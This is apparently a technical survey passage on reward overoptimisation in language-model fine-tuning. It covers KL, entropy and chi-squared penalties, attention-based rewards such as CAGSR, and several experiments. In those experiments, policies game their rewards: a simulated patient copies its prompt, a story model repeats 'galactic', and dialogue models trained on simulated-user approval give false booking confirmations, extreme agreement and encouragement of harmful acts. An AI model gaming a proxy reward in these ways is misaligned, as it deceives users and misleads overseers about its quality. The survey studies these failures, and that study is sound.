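We now replace the bonus with a KL penalty. We assume the reference policy writes the honest reply with probability 0.899, the exploit with probability 0.001, and junk with a total probability of 0.1.

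| Coefficient (b) | Honest | Exploit | Junk | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 1.80 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.97 |
| 0.2 | 85.8% | 14.2% | under 0.01% | 2.14 |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 96.1% | under 0.01% | 2.96 |

As b falls, the honest share first rises, because the reward moves probability away from junk. It peaks at about 99% near b = 0.57 and then collapses, while the average proxy reward keeps rising. This is overoptimisation, and it occurs here without any noise or training error.

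The best policy produces the exploit more often than the honest reply when the exploit's lead in reward, divided by b, exceeds the natural logarithm of the ratio of the honest reply's probability to the exploit's under the reference policy. In the example, the lead is 1 and the ratio is 899, so this happens when b is below 1/ln 899, or about 0.147. If the reference policy had written the exploit 10% of the time and the honest reply 80%, the threshold would be about 0.48, and b = 0.2 would no longer be safe. A KL penalty therefore protects against exploits that the reference policy rarely produces, but offers little protection against those it already produces often.

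The rule also shows that a small coefficient does little to restrain the best policy. If an exploit scored 0.2 points higher than an honest reply, the best policy at a coefficient of 0.01, the larger of the two that Gandhi and colleagues give, would produce the exploit more often unless the reference policy made it more than 485 million times rarer than the honest reply.

Using both terms together does not combine their advantages. With a bonus of weight a and a penalty of coefficient b, the best policy is proportional to

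π_ref(y)^(b/(a+b)) × exp(r(y)/(a+b))

The exponent on the reference probability is below 1, so the bonus flattens the reference policy. In the example, the best policy under a KL penalty with b = 0.5 gives the honest reply a probability of 99.0%. Adding an entropy bonus with a = 0.5 lowers that to 39.7% and raises the total probability of junk to 56.7%, assuming all junk strings are equally likely under the reference policy.

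### How a summed bonus pays for length

The example ignores reply length. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each further token can add to the entropy bonus but never reduce it. As Çağatan and Akgün point out, a policy can raise the bonus by producing longer replies.

Suppose the policy always has four equally good next tokens and picks one at random. Each token adds ln 4, or 1.386 nats, of entropy, so a 20-token reply has 27.7 nats and a 200-token reply has 277. Even with an entropy weight of 0.01, the longer reply gets about 2.5 more in bonus, which is more than the difference in proxy reward between the honest reply and junk. The formula for the best policy gives the same result because there are 4^20 ways to write the short reply and 4^200 ways to write the long one, and every version adds to the total probability of its length.

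A KL penalty is based on the logarithm of π/π_ref at each token, which is zero wherever the two policies agree. Continuing a response exactly as the reference policy would therefore neither raises nor lowers the penalty, so a KL penalty does not reward length the way an entropy bonus does.

Çağatan and Akgün's remedy is to divide the bonus by the number of tokens, |y|, so that the reward becomes

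r(y) − (β/|y|) × ln π(y)

In the four-word example, both replies now receive 1.386β, so the longer one no longer gains from its length. But the bonus still rewards randomness. Five tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 average 10.8 nats each, compared with 1.386 in the four-word example, and a predictable but necessary phrase lowers a reply's average.

The division also weakens the bonus for longer replies, so it does less to restrain the policy from acting on tiny differences in score. If all replies have L tokens, the new term is an ordinary entropy bonus with weight β/L, and the odds between two replies are exp(L × (r_A − r_B)/β). With β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.01, which could easily be an error of the reward model, the better-scoring reply is about 7 times as likely at 20 tokens and about 485 million times as likely at 200 tokens.

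The formula for the best policy can also be solved for the reward that would make a given policy best. With a KL penalty, this reward is b ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses that expression to train a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, since the constant cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. Çağatan and Akgün show that the entropy version, a ln π(y) plus a constant, gives the core of Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which needs no reference policy. SimPO also divides the log-probability by reply length and requires a margin between the two replies. Neither addition follows from the derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün call both empirical modifications. Their training runs, which used the length-normalised bonus as part of the reward, did not reliably avoid overoptimisation.

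### The case for entropy

One argument for entropy is that it rewards variety, and good behaviour may come in more varieties than bad. If the junk in the example is replaced with 999 more honest wordings, each with a reward of 2, then at a = 0.2 the honest wordings together get 87% of the probability and the single exploit gets 13%. A narrow exploit, such as one fixed phrase that the reward model overrates, could therefore become less likely than ordinary conversation. But at a = 0.1 the honest share falls to 4%, and an exploit such as flattery or an invented detail can also be worded in a great many ways. The argument also works only if something else excludes the junk.

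Eysenbach and Levine (2021) make a more formal argument in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, treating the proxy reward as uncertain. They imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then chooses, from a limited set, the change to the reward that hurts the policy most. They prove that the policy's average reward under that change equals its average original reward plus its entropy. Maximising reward plus entropy therefore maximises the average reward under the worst change in the set.

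For a single reply and a bonus of weight a, the altered reward r′ belongs to the set if

the sum over all replies of exp((r(y) − r′(y))/a) ≤ 1

The theorem assumes that the original reward is finite and that the policy gives every action a nonzero probability. In tasks with several steps, the condition applies on average over the situations the policy encounters. Eysenbach and Levine also give the adversary an adjustable allowance. For a finite list of replies, the equality is exact when the allowance is zero, as in the condition above. A larger allowance lowers every policy's worst case by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

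The theorem covers an exploit only if the true reward is in the adversary's set of possible alterations. If the true reward of the exploit is 0 instead of 3, its term in the sum is exp(3/a), which is above 1 for every a, so the true reward is outside the set. No alteration in the set lowers the reward of any reply. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues prove this in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) and conclude that, on this analysis, an entropy bonus makes a policy robust only to increases in reward.

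Brekelmans and colleagues get a more useful set by analysing the KL penalty instead. An altered reward belongs to their set if

the sum over all replies of π_ref(y) × exp((r(y) − r′(y))/b) ≤ 1

For every r′ in the set, the policy's average altered reward is at least its average proxy reward minus b × KL. This bound holds if both policies are proper probability distributions over a finite list of actions and the adversary chooses r′ from the set. The adversary can now lower some rewards if it raises others.

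With a uniform reference policy, this result also covers an entropy bonus. The best policy is the same, but the set is larger because the guaranteed amount is lower by *a* ln N. The two papers disagree because of this constant. Eysenbach and Levine found, to their surprise, that a heavier entropy bonus shrinks the set of rewards to which a policy is robust, but Brekelmans and colleagues show that the set grows once the constant is included.

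Their condition also limits how far the reward of any one reply can fall. No term may exceed 1, so the cut can be at most b × ln(1/π_ref(y)). The exploit in the example has a reference probability of 0.001, so its limit is 6.9b. Suppose the true rewards are 2 for the honest reply and 0 for everything else, so that the exploit's reward is cut by 3. At b = 1, the set includes this cut if the rewards of the other replies rise by about 0.02. At b = 0.1, where the exploit takes 96% of the probability, the largest possible cut is 0.69, so a cut of 3 is far outside the set.

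Even when the exploit is inside the set, the guaranteed reward may be too low to be useful. An entropy bonus with a = 1 permits almost the same cut, since the uniform distribution gives the exploit a probability of 1/1,002. After the small rise of 0.02 is subtracted, the theorem guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.006. The actual average is 0.014 out of a possible 2, because the policy writes junk 97% of the time. With a KL penalty and b = 1, the guaranteed average is 1.89 and the actual average is 1.96. Both guarantees hold, but the one for an entropy bonus over free text is too low to be useful.

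### When a small divergence allows an unlimited reward

The KL penalty worked well in the example at b = 1, where the largest error was 3 points, but much larger errors can make it fail at any coefficient. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, then some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more utility than the original model.

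A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, but error has no upper limit, and a reply from the reference policy has an error above t with probability 1/t³ for any t of at least 1. The new policy behaves like the reference policy 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1% of the time, it draws a reply from those whose error is above some threshold.

| Error threshold | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats), at most |
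|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.028 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 0.041 |

Utility changes by at most 0.001 in every row, since the policy changes its behaviour in only one case in a thousand. The reward grows in proportion to the threshold, but the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. Making the special cases rarer while raising the threshold could push the divergence towards zero and the proxy reward towards infinity. The formula for the best policy does not apply here, because Z is infinite for every b. However large the coefficient, every policy has an alternative with a higher score.

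A light-tailed error yields a much smaller gain in proxy reward for the same KL divergence. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t), a gain of 15 from one case in a thousand would require errors above 15,000 in those cases and add about 15 nats of KL divergence. With a coefficient above 1, the penalty would then exceed the gain.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed, the best policies reach arbitrarily high utility as the KL penalty gets weaker. This result requires utility to have no upper limit, which is a strong assumption about a conversation. The honest-exploit example shows that light tails alone are not enough. Its rewards are bounded, so its errors are as light-tailed as possible, yet the best policy at b = 0.1 still favors the exploit. In that example, utility cannot exceed 2, and the error belongs to a reply that has no value.

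How much the heavy-tail result matters depends on the reward. Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring text to measure the tails of existing reward models and found the results consistent with light-tailed errors. They present the heavy-tail result mainly as a warning about future sources of reward. A judge that awards 0 to 2 points and the coverage term of an attention reward are both bounded, so neither can have a heavy-tailed error. For rewards like these, the danger in theory is a coefficient too small for the size of the error.

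### A penalty that grows faster for rare replies

Both failures have the same cause. Making a reply certain when its reference probability is p costs only ln(1/p) in KL divergence, or 6.9 nats for a reply with a probability of one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this is too weak to prevent overfitting to the preference data, and propose using the chi-squared divergence:

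χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = the sum over all replies of π(y)²/π_ref(y), minus 1

If a policy makes one reply certain, its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is 1/p − 1, where p is the reply's probability under the reference policy. The divergence is 999 for a reply with a probability of one in a thousand and 999,999 for one with a probability of one in a million. It remains small for common replies. When the share of "Okay" openings rises from 1% to 60%, the KL divergence is at least 2.09 nats and the chi-squared divergence is at least 35.2.

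Huang and colleagues' method, χ²-preference optimisation, is a small change to DPO. Where DPO uses ln(π/π_ref), the new method uses π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref). This corresponds to a penalty of b times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. If z is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), the best policy satisfies

b × (z + ln z) = r(y) − λ

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Under a KL penalty alone, z grows exponentially with the reward. With the extra term, z grows roughly in proportion to the reward once it is large. The table applies both penalties to the honest-exploit example.

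| Coefficient (b) | Honest, KL only | Exploit, KL only | Honest, with chi-squared | Exploit, with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 0.3% | 96.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 96.1% | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| 0.001 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 1.1% | 98.9% |

Under the combined penalty, the exploit overtakes the honest reply at b ≈ 0.002, compared with 0.147 under the KL penalty. Some of this difference arises because the combined penalty is larger at the same coefficient, and at b = 1 it slows the removal of junk. But its advantage grows as the exploit becomes rarer. If the exploit's reference probability were one in a million, the crossing would fall only to about 0.073 under the KL penalty, but to about 0.000002 under the combined penalty.

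The chi-squared term also closes the heavy-tail loophole if the proxy reward has finite variance under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gain in average proxy reward is at most the square root of the product of that variance and χ². A large gain therefore requires a large divergence. In the three rows of the heavy-tail table, χ² is about 1, 1 million and 1 trillion.

Like the KL penalty, the combined penalty suppresses rare good replies as much as equally rare exploits. If the rare reply in the example had a true reward of 3, it would be the best reply, but the combined penalty would limit its probability to 0.9% at b = 0.1.

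Huang and colleagues' formal guarantee applies to offline alignment, in which the policy learns only from a fixed set of preference pairs. The amount of data needed depends on how well the data cover a single comparison policy, whereas weaker guarantees require good coverage of every policy the method might consider. Chi-squared divergence is suited to measuring coverage because 1 + χ² is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own replies. If the reference policy produced the data, a high average means that the policy relies on replies the data rarely include.

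Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, note that the chi-squared method's guarantee assumes preference data collected from the initial policy, whereas developers often reuse data from other models. They construct a case with three possible replies in which the method fails without this assumption. The data cover the best reply well, but a poor reply appears in very few comparisons and wins by luck. Such luck is common. Even when one reply is a full point better than another, it loses about 27% of comparisons. The method treats the lucky win as evidence and gives the poor reply too much probability.

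In the proof, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy computes its probabilities from one adjustable score per reply, also between 0 and 1, and the best such policy has a bounded KL divergence from the reference. For any dataset of at least two comparisons, the trained policy has at least a 9.9% chance of losing more than 0.15 in average true reward. This result covers DPO and SimPO at every setting, and the chi-squared method for coefficients up to 1/3. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in real preference data.

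## Experiments that reward a model's attention

The formula for an attention reward predicts which behaviour would score highest, but only a training run can show whether a policy learns it. The two CAGSR studies report better replies but hardly measure exploitation. In a later study of simulated patients, models rewarded for attending to one part of the prompt began to copy that part, a clear case of exploitation. In this section, "entropy" means attention entropy unless written as "policy entropy".

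### CAGSR on single replies

*A Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* tested the reward on an encoder-decoder model with about 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on example replies, then ran PPO with four candidate replies per prompt. Their results come from a dataset of 5,000 instructions with reference replies, with a tenth held out for testing. A classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 for being on topic, and ROUGE-L measured word overlap with the reference reply. Annotators also rated replies to 300 test prompts from 1 to 5.

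| Training | Relevance | ROUGE-L | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.72 | 0.33 | 3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on synthetic preferences | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.5 |
| CAGSR | 0.83 | 0.39 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on 1,000 human-labelled prompts | 0.87 | 0.44 | 4.0 |

The human ratings are the best evidence that the replies improved. The classifier's relevance score is weaker evidence, because the reward favours attention to the prompt's keywords, and a policy that repeats those keywords might raise both the reward and the score. The repetition penalty in this version counts only repeats within the reply, so it would not discourage copying keywords from the prompt.

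The paper gives no margin of error for these figures and mentions no repeated runs. It also claims that CAGSR lowers perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, but reports no perplexity figure. The model trained on a thousand labelled prompts did better on all three measures, so the case for CAGSR depends on how much those labels cost.

The researchers also removed the coverage, focus and repetition terms one at a time. They report that performance fell each time, but not by how much. The size of each drop matters because the focus term can outweigh the coverage term at the published weights. If removing the coverage term barely changed the results, the improvement would have little to do with attention to the important words.

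### CAGSR on three-turn dialogues

For dialogue, Kiruluta and colleagues used 5,000 customer-support conversations of three to five turns. Each turn had a recommended reply. During training, the policy generated up to eight candidate replies per turn, a simple simulator supplied the user's messages, and each conversation stopped after three turns. The coherence score combines two measures of similarity to the recommended reply. The consistency score is the share of turns that a classifier marks as on topic. Three annotators rated 200 test dialogues for helpfulness on a five-point scale.

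| Training | Coherence | Consistency | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.66 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 3.0 ± 0.2 |
| CAGSR, each turn scored alone | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 3.6 ± 0.2 |
| CAGSR, whole history scored | 0.77 ± 0.01 | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 3.8 ± 0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on 1,000 human-labelled examples | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 0.85 ± 0.01 | 4.2 ± 0.1 |

The paper doesn't explain the ± figures. If they are margins of error, the gain over supervised training is well outside them, but the gain from scoring the whole history is not. The ranges for the two CAGSR versions meet at 0.76 for coherence and 0.80 for consistency, and they overlap for helpfulness. Part of the gain over supervised training could also come from how the models selected words at test time. Kiruluta and colleagues specify that the supervised model always used the most probable next word, but they don't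 specify a test-time rule for the other models.

In the maths experiment, which used word problems with a single right answer, the share of exact matches rose from 0.61 with supervised training to 0.71 with the history-aware reward. Copying keywords from a problem would not produce its answer, and the reward never used the answer. This suggests that an attention reward can select for useful behaviour, at least over a short training run.

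The ablation mentioned earlier is the only comparison in either paper with and without the entropy clamp. Removing the clamp lowered consistency by 2%, to about 0.79, still slightly above the 0.78 for scoring each turn alone. Human evaluators noticed that the model without the clamp tended to fixate on the first prompt or another early piece of context. This matches the failure the clamp was meant to prevent, but the ablation has no results table, entropy measurements or breakdown of attention by turn.

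Neither paper reports how often a policy raised its reward without improving its reply, so CAGSR has no measured exploitation rate, with or without the clamp. Three turns is also a short test for a problem that arises in long dialogue histories. The opening message usually states the customer's problem, so it may be appropriate for a reply at turn three to return to it.

Other researchers would have trouble repeating the study. Kiruluta and colleagues modified vLLM, a program for running language models, and identify their version by the tag "abc123", which looks like a placeholder. The abstract and the formula also contradict each other, so it is unclear whether the code rewarded or penalised narrow attention.

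The paper also describes the critic inconsistently, as predicting the reward a reply earned in one part and the reward of the best candidate in another. With candidate rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, a critic that learned the second target perfectly would give advantages of −5, −4, −3 and 0, so the update would not reinforce even the best reply. An overestimate doesn't bias a basic policy-gradient update, but it makes each update noisier.

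### Training a simulated patient

In *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation*, Naduvilakandy, Jang and Al Hasan train a model to play a patient with substance use disorder, so that novice counsellors can practise. The prompt has four sections: a task description, the patient's history, one psychological trait drawn from that history, and the counsellor's question. The histories are rewritten Reddit posts about drug use. The researchers collected 1,828 posts, got 366 usable histories and kept 29 of them for the final test. Each patient answers 17 fixed questions, one per type of trait, and every exchange is a single turn.

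The model first learned to imitate dialogues written by GPT-5, then trained on 740 preference pairs with DPO, and finally trained with GRPO using a reward for attention and length.

The main part of the attention reward is the expression given earlier, 0.6f + 0.4q + 0.6 × f^0.6 × q^0.4, where f is the share of attention on the trait and q the share on the question. Naduvilakandy and colleagues take the attention weights from the last layer, average them over heads and reply tokens, and rescale them so that the four sections add up to one. The rescaling discards the attention between reply tokens. If only 10% of the attention goes to the prompt, split 60–40 between trait and question, f is 0.6 and q is 0.4, the same as if all the attention had gone to the prompt. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the reply drew much on the prompt.

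The length reward is −1 for replies of up to 30 words. It rises to 0 at 40 words and to 1 at 130, and stays at 1 for longer replies. Naduvilakandy and colleagues describe it as a guard against replies that are too short or too long, but a reply of 500 words gets the full reward. The total reward weights attention at 0.9 and length at 0.1. The researchers preferred these weights because they gave the best balance between the two rewards during training, a criterion that includes no outside measure of whether the patient was convincing.

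They then trained three more models, each on only one part of the reward. The table gives ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words between a reply and a section of the prompt, from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (all the same words).

| Reward | Overlap with the trait text | Overlap with the question | Replies under 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the trait only | 0.532 | 0.028 | 98.4% |
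| Attention to the question only | 0.023 | 0.647 | 94.7% |
| Length only | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0% |
| Full reward | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0% |

When the reward covered only attention to the trait, the policy wrote very short replies made largely of the trait text. When it covered only attention to the question, the simulated patient tended to answer the counsellor by repeating the question. Overlap in pairs of adjacent words was also high, at 0.485 for the trait and 0.554 for the question, so the models were reproducing whole phrases. Naduvilakandy and colleagues read samples and confirmed that many replies closely mirrored or copied the prompt, though they don't give a count.

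The paper first states that each reward signal "behaves as intended", then calls the copying reward hacking in the next paragraph. The first description fits only the proxy, since each model learned to produce replies that score well on the attention it was rewarded for. The intended objective was a believable patient, and a patient who repeats the counsellor's question is useless for practice.

Copying is an easy way to earn this reward. To reproduce a phrase, a model has to look up each next word in the source, so it attends to the source at nearly every step. Keeping the reply short also raises the reward, which is an average over tokens. Suppose a policy copies five words with 90% of its attention on the trait, for an average of 0.90. If it then adds 45 words of ordinary conversation with 20% of its attention on the trait, the average drops to 0.27.

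### What stopped the copying

Unlike the attention-only versions, the full reward covers both sections and includes length. Naduvilakandy and colleagues did not train a model on both attention terms without the length reward, so their results can't show which of these changes prevented the copying. They credit the weighted combination with preventing it.

Length could have been enough, despite its small weight. Take a short reply that copies the trait with all its prompt attention there, and a long ordinary reply with 30% on the trait and 20% on the question. Leaving out the small bonus for dense attention, the full formula gives these scores:

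| Invented reply | Attention part | Length part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait copied, under 30 words | 0.54 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary reply, over 130 words | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Trait and question both copied, under 30 words | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.64 |

Including length reverses the ranking of the first two replies. The third reply, whose attention is split 60–40, scores higher than both, so the formula can still be exploited. The policy trained on the full reward didn't produce replies like the third, since all its replies were longer than 40 words. One possible reason is that shortening a reply from 130 words towards 30 lowers the full reward at every step, whereas it didn't lower the reward in the attention-only runs.

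The length-only model's overlap scores are close to those of the model trained with the full reward: 0.047 against 0.056 for the trait, and 0.081 against 0.093 for the question. By these measures, the attention terms added almost nothing to the text. They may have improved the replies in ways that word overlap misses. The replies may also have stayed much as they would have been with the length reward alone, even though the paper's reward curve shows that the attention score rose during training.

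A low overlap score doesn't rule out copying in the long replies either. ROUGE-1 usually combines the share of the source that reappears in the reply with the share of the reply that comes from the source. A 130-word reply that contains all of a five-word trait text, and no other words from it, would score only about 0.07. The full-reward model's 0.056 could therefore reflect paraphrase or a fair amount of copying within long replies.

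The paper's other evaluations don't isolate the attention reward. A language model checked whether the traits that GPT-5 had identified in each history were reflected in the replies. It found at least a partial match for 56.8% of the traits with the full system and 54.0% with an untuned Llama model. But the full system also had a trait detector and two earlier stages of training, and the paper gives no such score for the length-only model or for the model just before GRPO. The check would also count a trait copied word for word as a match.

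In the human evaluation, five computer science students checked 51 of the judge's matches but did not assess the patients. Counsellors could test what the attention terms add by comparing replies from the length-only and full-reward models without knowing which model produced each reply.

### Attention rewards tied to correct answers

Other researchers have used attention in training on tasks where a program can check the answer. In *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model, with about 46 million parameters, on a policy's attention weights and hidden states (the internal vectors that a transformer computes for each token). This attention process reward model learns to score the right solution higher in pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same maths problem.

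Han and colleagues added a second training objective to make sure the reward model used attention. They corrupted the attention weights of correct solutions and trained the reward model to score the corrupted versions lower. When they then shuffled the attention data and left the hidden states unchanged, the model's accuracy at picking the right solution fell from 78.6% to 62.5%. Without the second objective, accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 76.2%, which means the model trained that way had learned to ignore attention and rely on the hidden states.

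During reinforcement learning, the attention score adjusts an advantage that still depends on the answer:

advantage = ordinary advantage + β × (attention score − the group's mean attention score)

The adjustment applies only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If every answer in a group is wrong, the policy gains nothing from having the highest-scoring attention pattern. Han and colleagues also retrain the reward model periodically on new solutions, because the policy's attention changes during training and old examples become less reliable.

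These safeguards limit exploitation but do not rule it out. In a group that is half right and half wrong, GRPO gives a wrong answer an advantage of about −1. At β = 0.3, the wrong answer's attention score would have to exceed the group's mean by more than 3.3 points to make its advantage positive. For comparison, shuffling the attention data lowered the average score by about 1.5. But the formula has no cap, so an extreme score could still outweigh the answer check.

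The gains were modest. With GRPO and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average share of correct attempts on four maths benchmarks rose from 33.4% to 34.8%, and the share of problems with at least one correct solution in eight attempts rose from 52.6% to 56.0%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average share of correct attempts rose by only 0.2 points. Some of the benchmark differences amount to very few problems. For example, the 6.7-point gain on the 2025 AIME, which has 30 problems, is equivalent to solving two more.

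Han and colleagues varied β on the smaller model but did not measure exploitation. At a β of 0.5, the gains almost disappeared, and the model's shares of correct attempts on AIME and AMC, another competition set, were the same as without the attention score. They suggest that a large β weakens the reward for correct answers. Conversation has no such answer check, so a dialogue version would need another measure to anchor the score, perhaps human ratings of a sample of replies.

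Attention can also guide training without being rewarded. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, use it to decide which tokens get the most credit for an answer. They measure how much attention each token receives from later ones, take the top 40%, and multiply the advantage at those tokens by 1.5. The reward comes from a correctness check, and the multiplication doesn't change the sign of the advantage, so no attention pattern can turn a wrong answer into a rewarded one.

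On a number puzzle, this method raised accuracy from 52.6% to 60.4%, while boosting randomly chosen tokens gave 55.0%. Boosting the 40% of tokens that received the least attention cut an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on five maths benchmarks from 39.4 to 33.1. The results depended on which tokens were boosted, which is evidence that attention carries useful information about a text even when rewarding it directly would be risky.

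*Reinforced Attention Learning*, discussed earlier, falls between the two approaches because it trains the attention pattern but uses a separate reward to set the direction of each update. All three methods depend on the policy's own attention. *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (2025) describes a related problem in the reward models that judge replies, and attributes their errors to misallocated attention.

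### Whether attention explains the reply

CAGSR assumes that attention to a word is a sign that the model used it. Researchers dispute how far attention weights explain what a model does, and the first CAGSR paper acknowledges the debate. The second cites Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation* in support of the claim that attention tracks important words, although the title suggests the opposite.

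The dispute matters for a reward mainly because attention can change while the reply stays the same, as in the earlier case of two tokens with identical information. Han and colleagues prove that even when the tokens differ, different attention weights can give exactly the same output from a single attention step, provided the text has enough tokens. Each token supplies a value vector, and the output is the average of those vectors, weighted by attention. With vectors of 128 numbers, any text of more than 129 tokens is long enough.

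For example, suppose an attention reward uses the published CAGSR weights without the repetition term. Three tokens have single values of 0, 1 and 2, and only the middle token is important.

| Attention on the three tokens | Output | Entropy (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1 | 1.099 | −0.22 |
| All on the middle token | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Half on each outer token | 1 | 0.693 | −0.35 |

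The output is 1 in every row, so the next layer receives the same input and the choice of words cannot depend on the attention pattern. The reward still varies by 1.35 points. Real attention weights are never exactly zero, but they can be close enough to zero for the example to hold approximately.

Han and colleagues draw a different conclusion from their proof. They argue that because the same text can come from different internal processes, a reward based on text alone is incomplete and attention should be rewarded too. But if two attention patterns lead to the same output, preferring one of them can't improve that reply. It might still help on other prompts, where the two patterns would lead to different outputs.

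The researchers support their argument with a statistical test. They first predicted the quality of a solution's reasoning, as rated by a language model, from the problem and the solution's correctness and length. Adding the attention-based score explained about another 2% of the variation in quality. The rater worked only from the written solution and information about the correct answer, so the quality it rated was visible in the text. The test shows that the attention score adds some information to correctness and length, but not that it captures anything a careful reader would miss.

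Li and colleagues have more direct evidence that tokens receiving more attention have more influence on the text that follows. In 70 maths problems, they replaced a token that later tokens attended to heavily, let the model continue from there, and compared the new continuation with the original. They did the same with tokens that received little attention. The average overlap in content words between the new and original continuations was 0.53 after replacing a high-attention token and 0.63 after replacing a low-attention one. Overlap was lower for the high-attention token in 87% of trials.

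The model was also more uncertain about which token to write when it attended unusually far back in the text. Its policy entropy was 0.36 at those positions, compared with 0.24 at random positions.

Both results come from a base model that had not been trained with rewards for its attention. The link between attention and influence could weaken once training rewards attention directly, because the policy can learn patterns that score well but contribute little to the reply. Repeating the replacement test on a model before and after CAGSR training would show whether the link weakens.

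## How dialogue models exploit learned judges and user feedback in experiments

The simulated-patient policies copied their prompt because copying raised an attention score. Rewards based on a reply's text, or on someone's opinion of the reply, have also led to copying and other exploits. *Learning as Conversation* (Cai, Wan and colleagues, 2022) reported an early case. The table lists the main exploits and the evidence that exposed them.

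| Proxy reward | Behaviour that raised it | Study | Evidence of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with a passage | Copying the passage, whatever the user asked | Cai and colleagues | Coherence scores, ratings from people who chatted with the bot |
| Reward model for counselling | "Okay" openings, stacked questions, questions that offer two options | Baldo and colleagues | MindEval, counts of each habit across replies |
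| Reward model for stories | The word "galactic" in almost every story | Baldo and colleagues | A creative-writing benchmark, word counts |
| Small language model that compares a reply with a real one | Overlong replies, needless reaffirmation, superfluous questions, several options in parentheses, repetition of recent turns | Gandhi and colleagues | Probability of real replies, blind human comparisons |
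| Approval from simulated users | Encouraging harmful acts, false booking confirmations, extreme agreement | Williams and colleagues | Ratings by another language model, records of what the users did |

### Copying a passage to cover its information

Cai and colleagues trained a "teacher bot" to convey a short passage through conversation, so that the user would not have to read it. They called their reward coverage, but it measures shared words rather than attention. If P is the passage, H the conversation so far and U the bot's new message, the reward is

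coverage = ROUGE-1(P, H + U) − ROUGE-1(P, H)

Because of the subtraction, the bot gets no reward for repeating old material, but the formula doesn't depend on what the user asked. When the researchers trained on this reward alone, the bot copied sentences from the passage and disregarded the conversation. For example, when a user asked what Concorde was famous for, it gave the aircraft's dates of service.

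The researchers added a coherence reward from a classifier that had learned to tell the real next reply in a dialogue from later ones. To keep the bot fluent, they mixed reinforcement learning with ordinary training on human dialogues. They also recruited 24 people to chat with the bots, rate them, and say whether the conversation let them fill in missing words in five sentences from the passage. These are the results for news articles:

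| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Classifier's coherence score | Missing words recovered | Human coherence rating (1–3) | Overall human rating (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 0.52 | 28.1% | 2.28 | 1.87 |
| Coverage only | 81.5 | 0.25 | 58.6% | 2.14 | 2.37 |
| Coherence only | 30.5 | 0.85 | 40.2% | 2.40 | 1.93 |
| Both | 65.8 | 0.60 | 52.5% | 2.57 | 2.53 |

Rewarding coverage alone made the bot less responsive, but its overall rating still rose. The human evaluation may have inflated that rating, because the missing words came from sentences in the passage and a bot could supply them by reciting those sentences. Conversations that supplied fewer than two of the words lost a point from their overall rating.

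On abstracts of research papers, training on the coherence reward alone raised the classifier's score from 0.57 to 0.81, but the overall human rating fell from 1.40 to 1.25. Some replies misstated the passage. The classifier could not penalise these errors because its input included only the conversation and the reply, not the passage.

### Habits that a preference reward model overrates

A learned reward model has no formula to inspect, so researchers have to look for exploits in the replies. As part of a penalty method covered later, Baldo and colleagues used a language model to read samples of training replies and describe suspicious habits, and it found 20 in counselling. They then looked for these habits in a policy trained on the reward model alone. By the end of training, more than 90% of its replies showed at least one, and the average reply showed more than four, almost three times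 the figure at the start.

The policy worsened mostly in style. Its score on MindEval's scale for natural, non-formulaic counsellor language fell from 3.29 at its best checkpoint to 2.52 late in training, while its clinical accuracy score fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

Habits also spread to text that the reward model never scored. In the story-writing experiment, the policy reasoned before it wrote, and only the story was scored. The share of reasoning passages that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from still rose from 1% to 59%. The reasoning is part of the input for the story, so training can reinforce patterns in the reasoning that accompany high-scoring stories.

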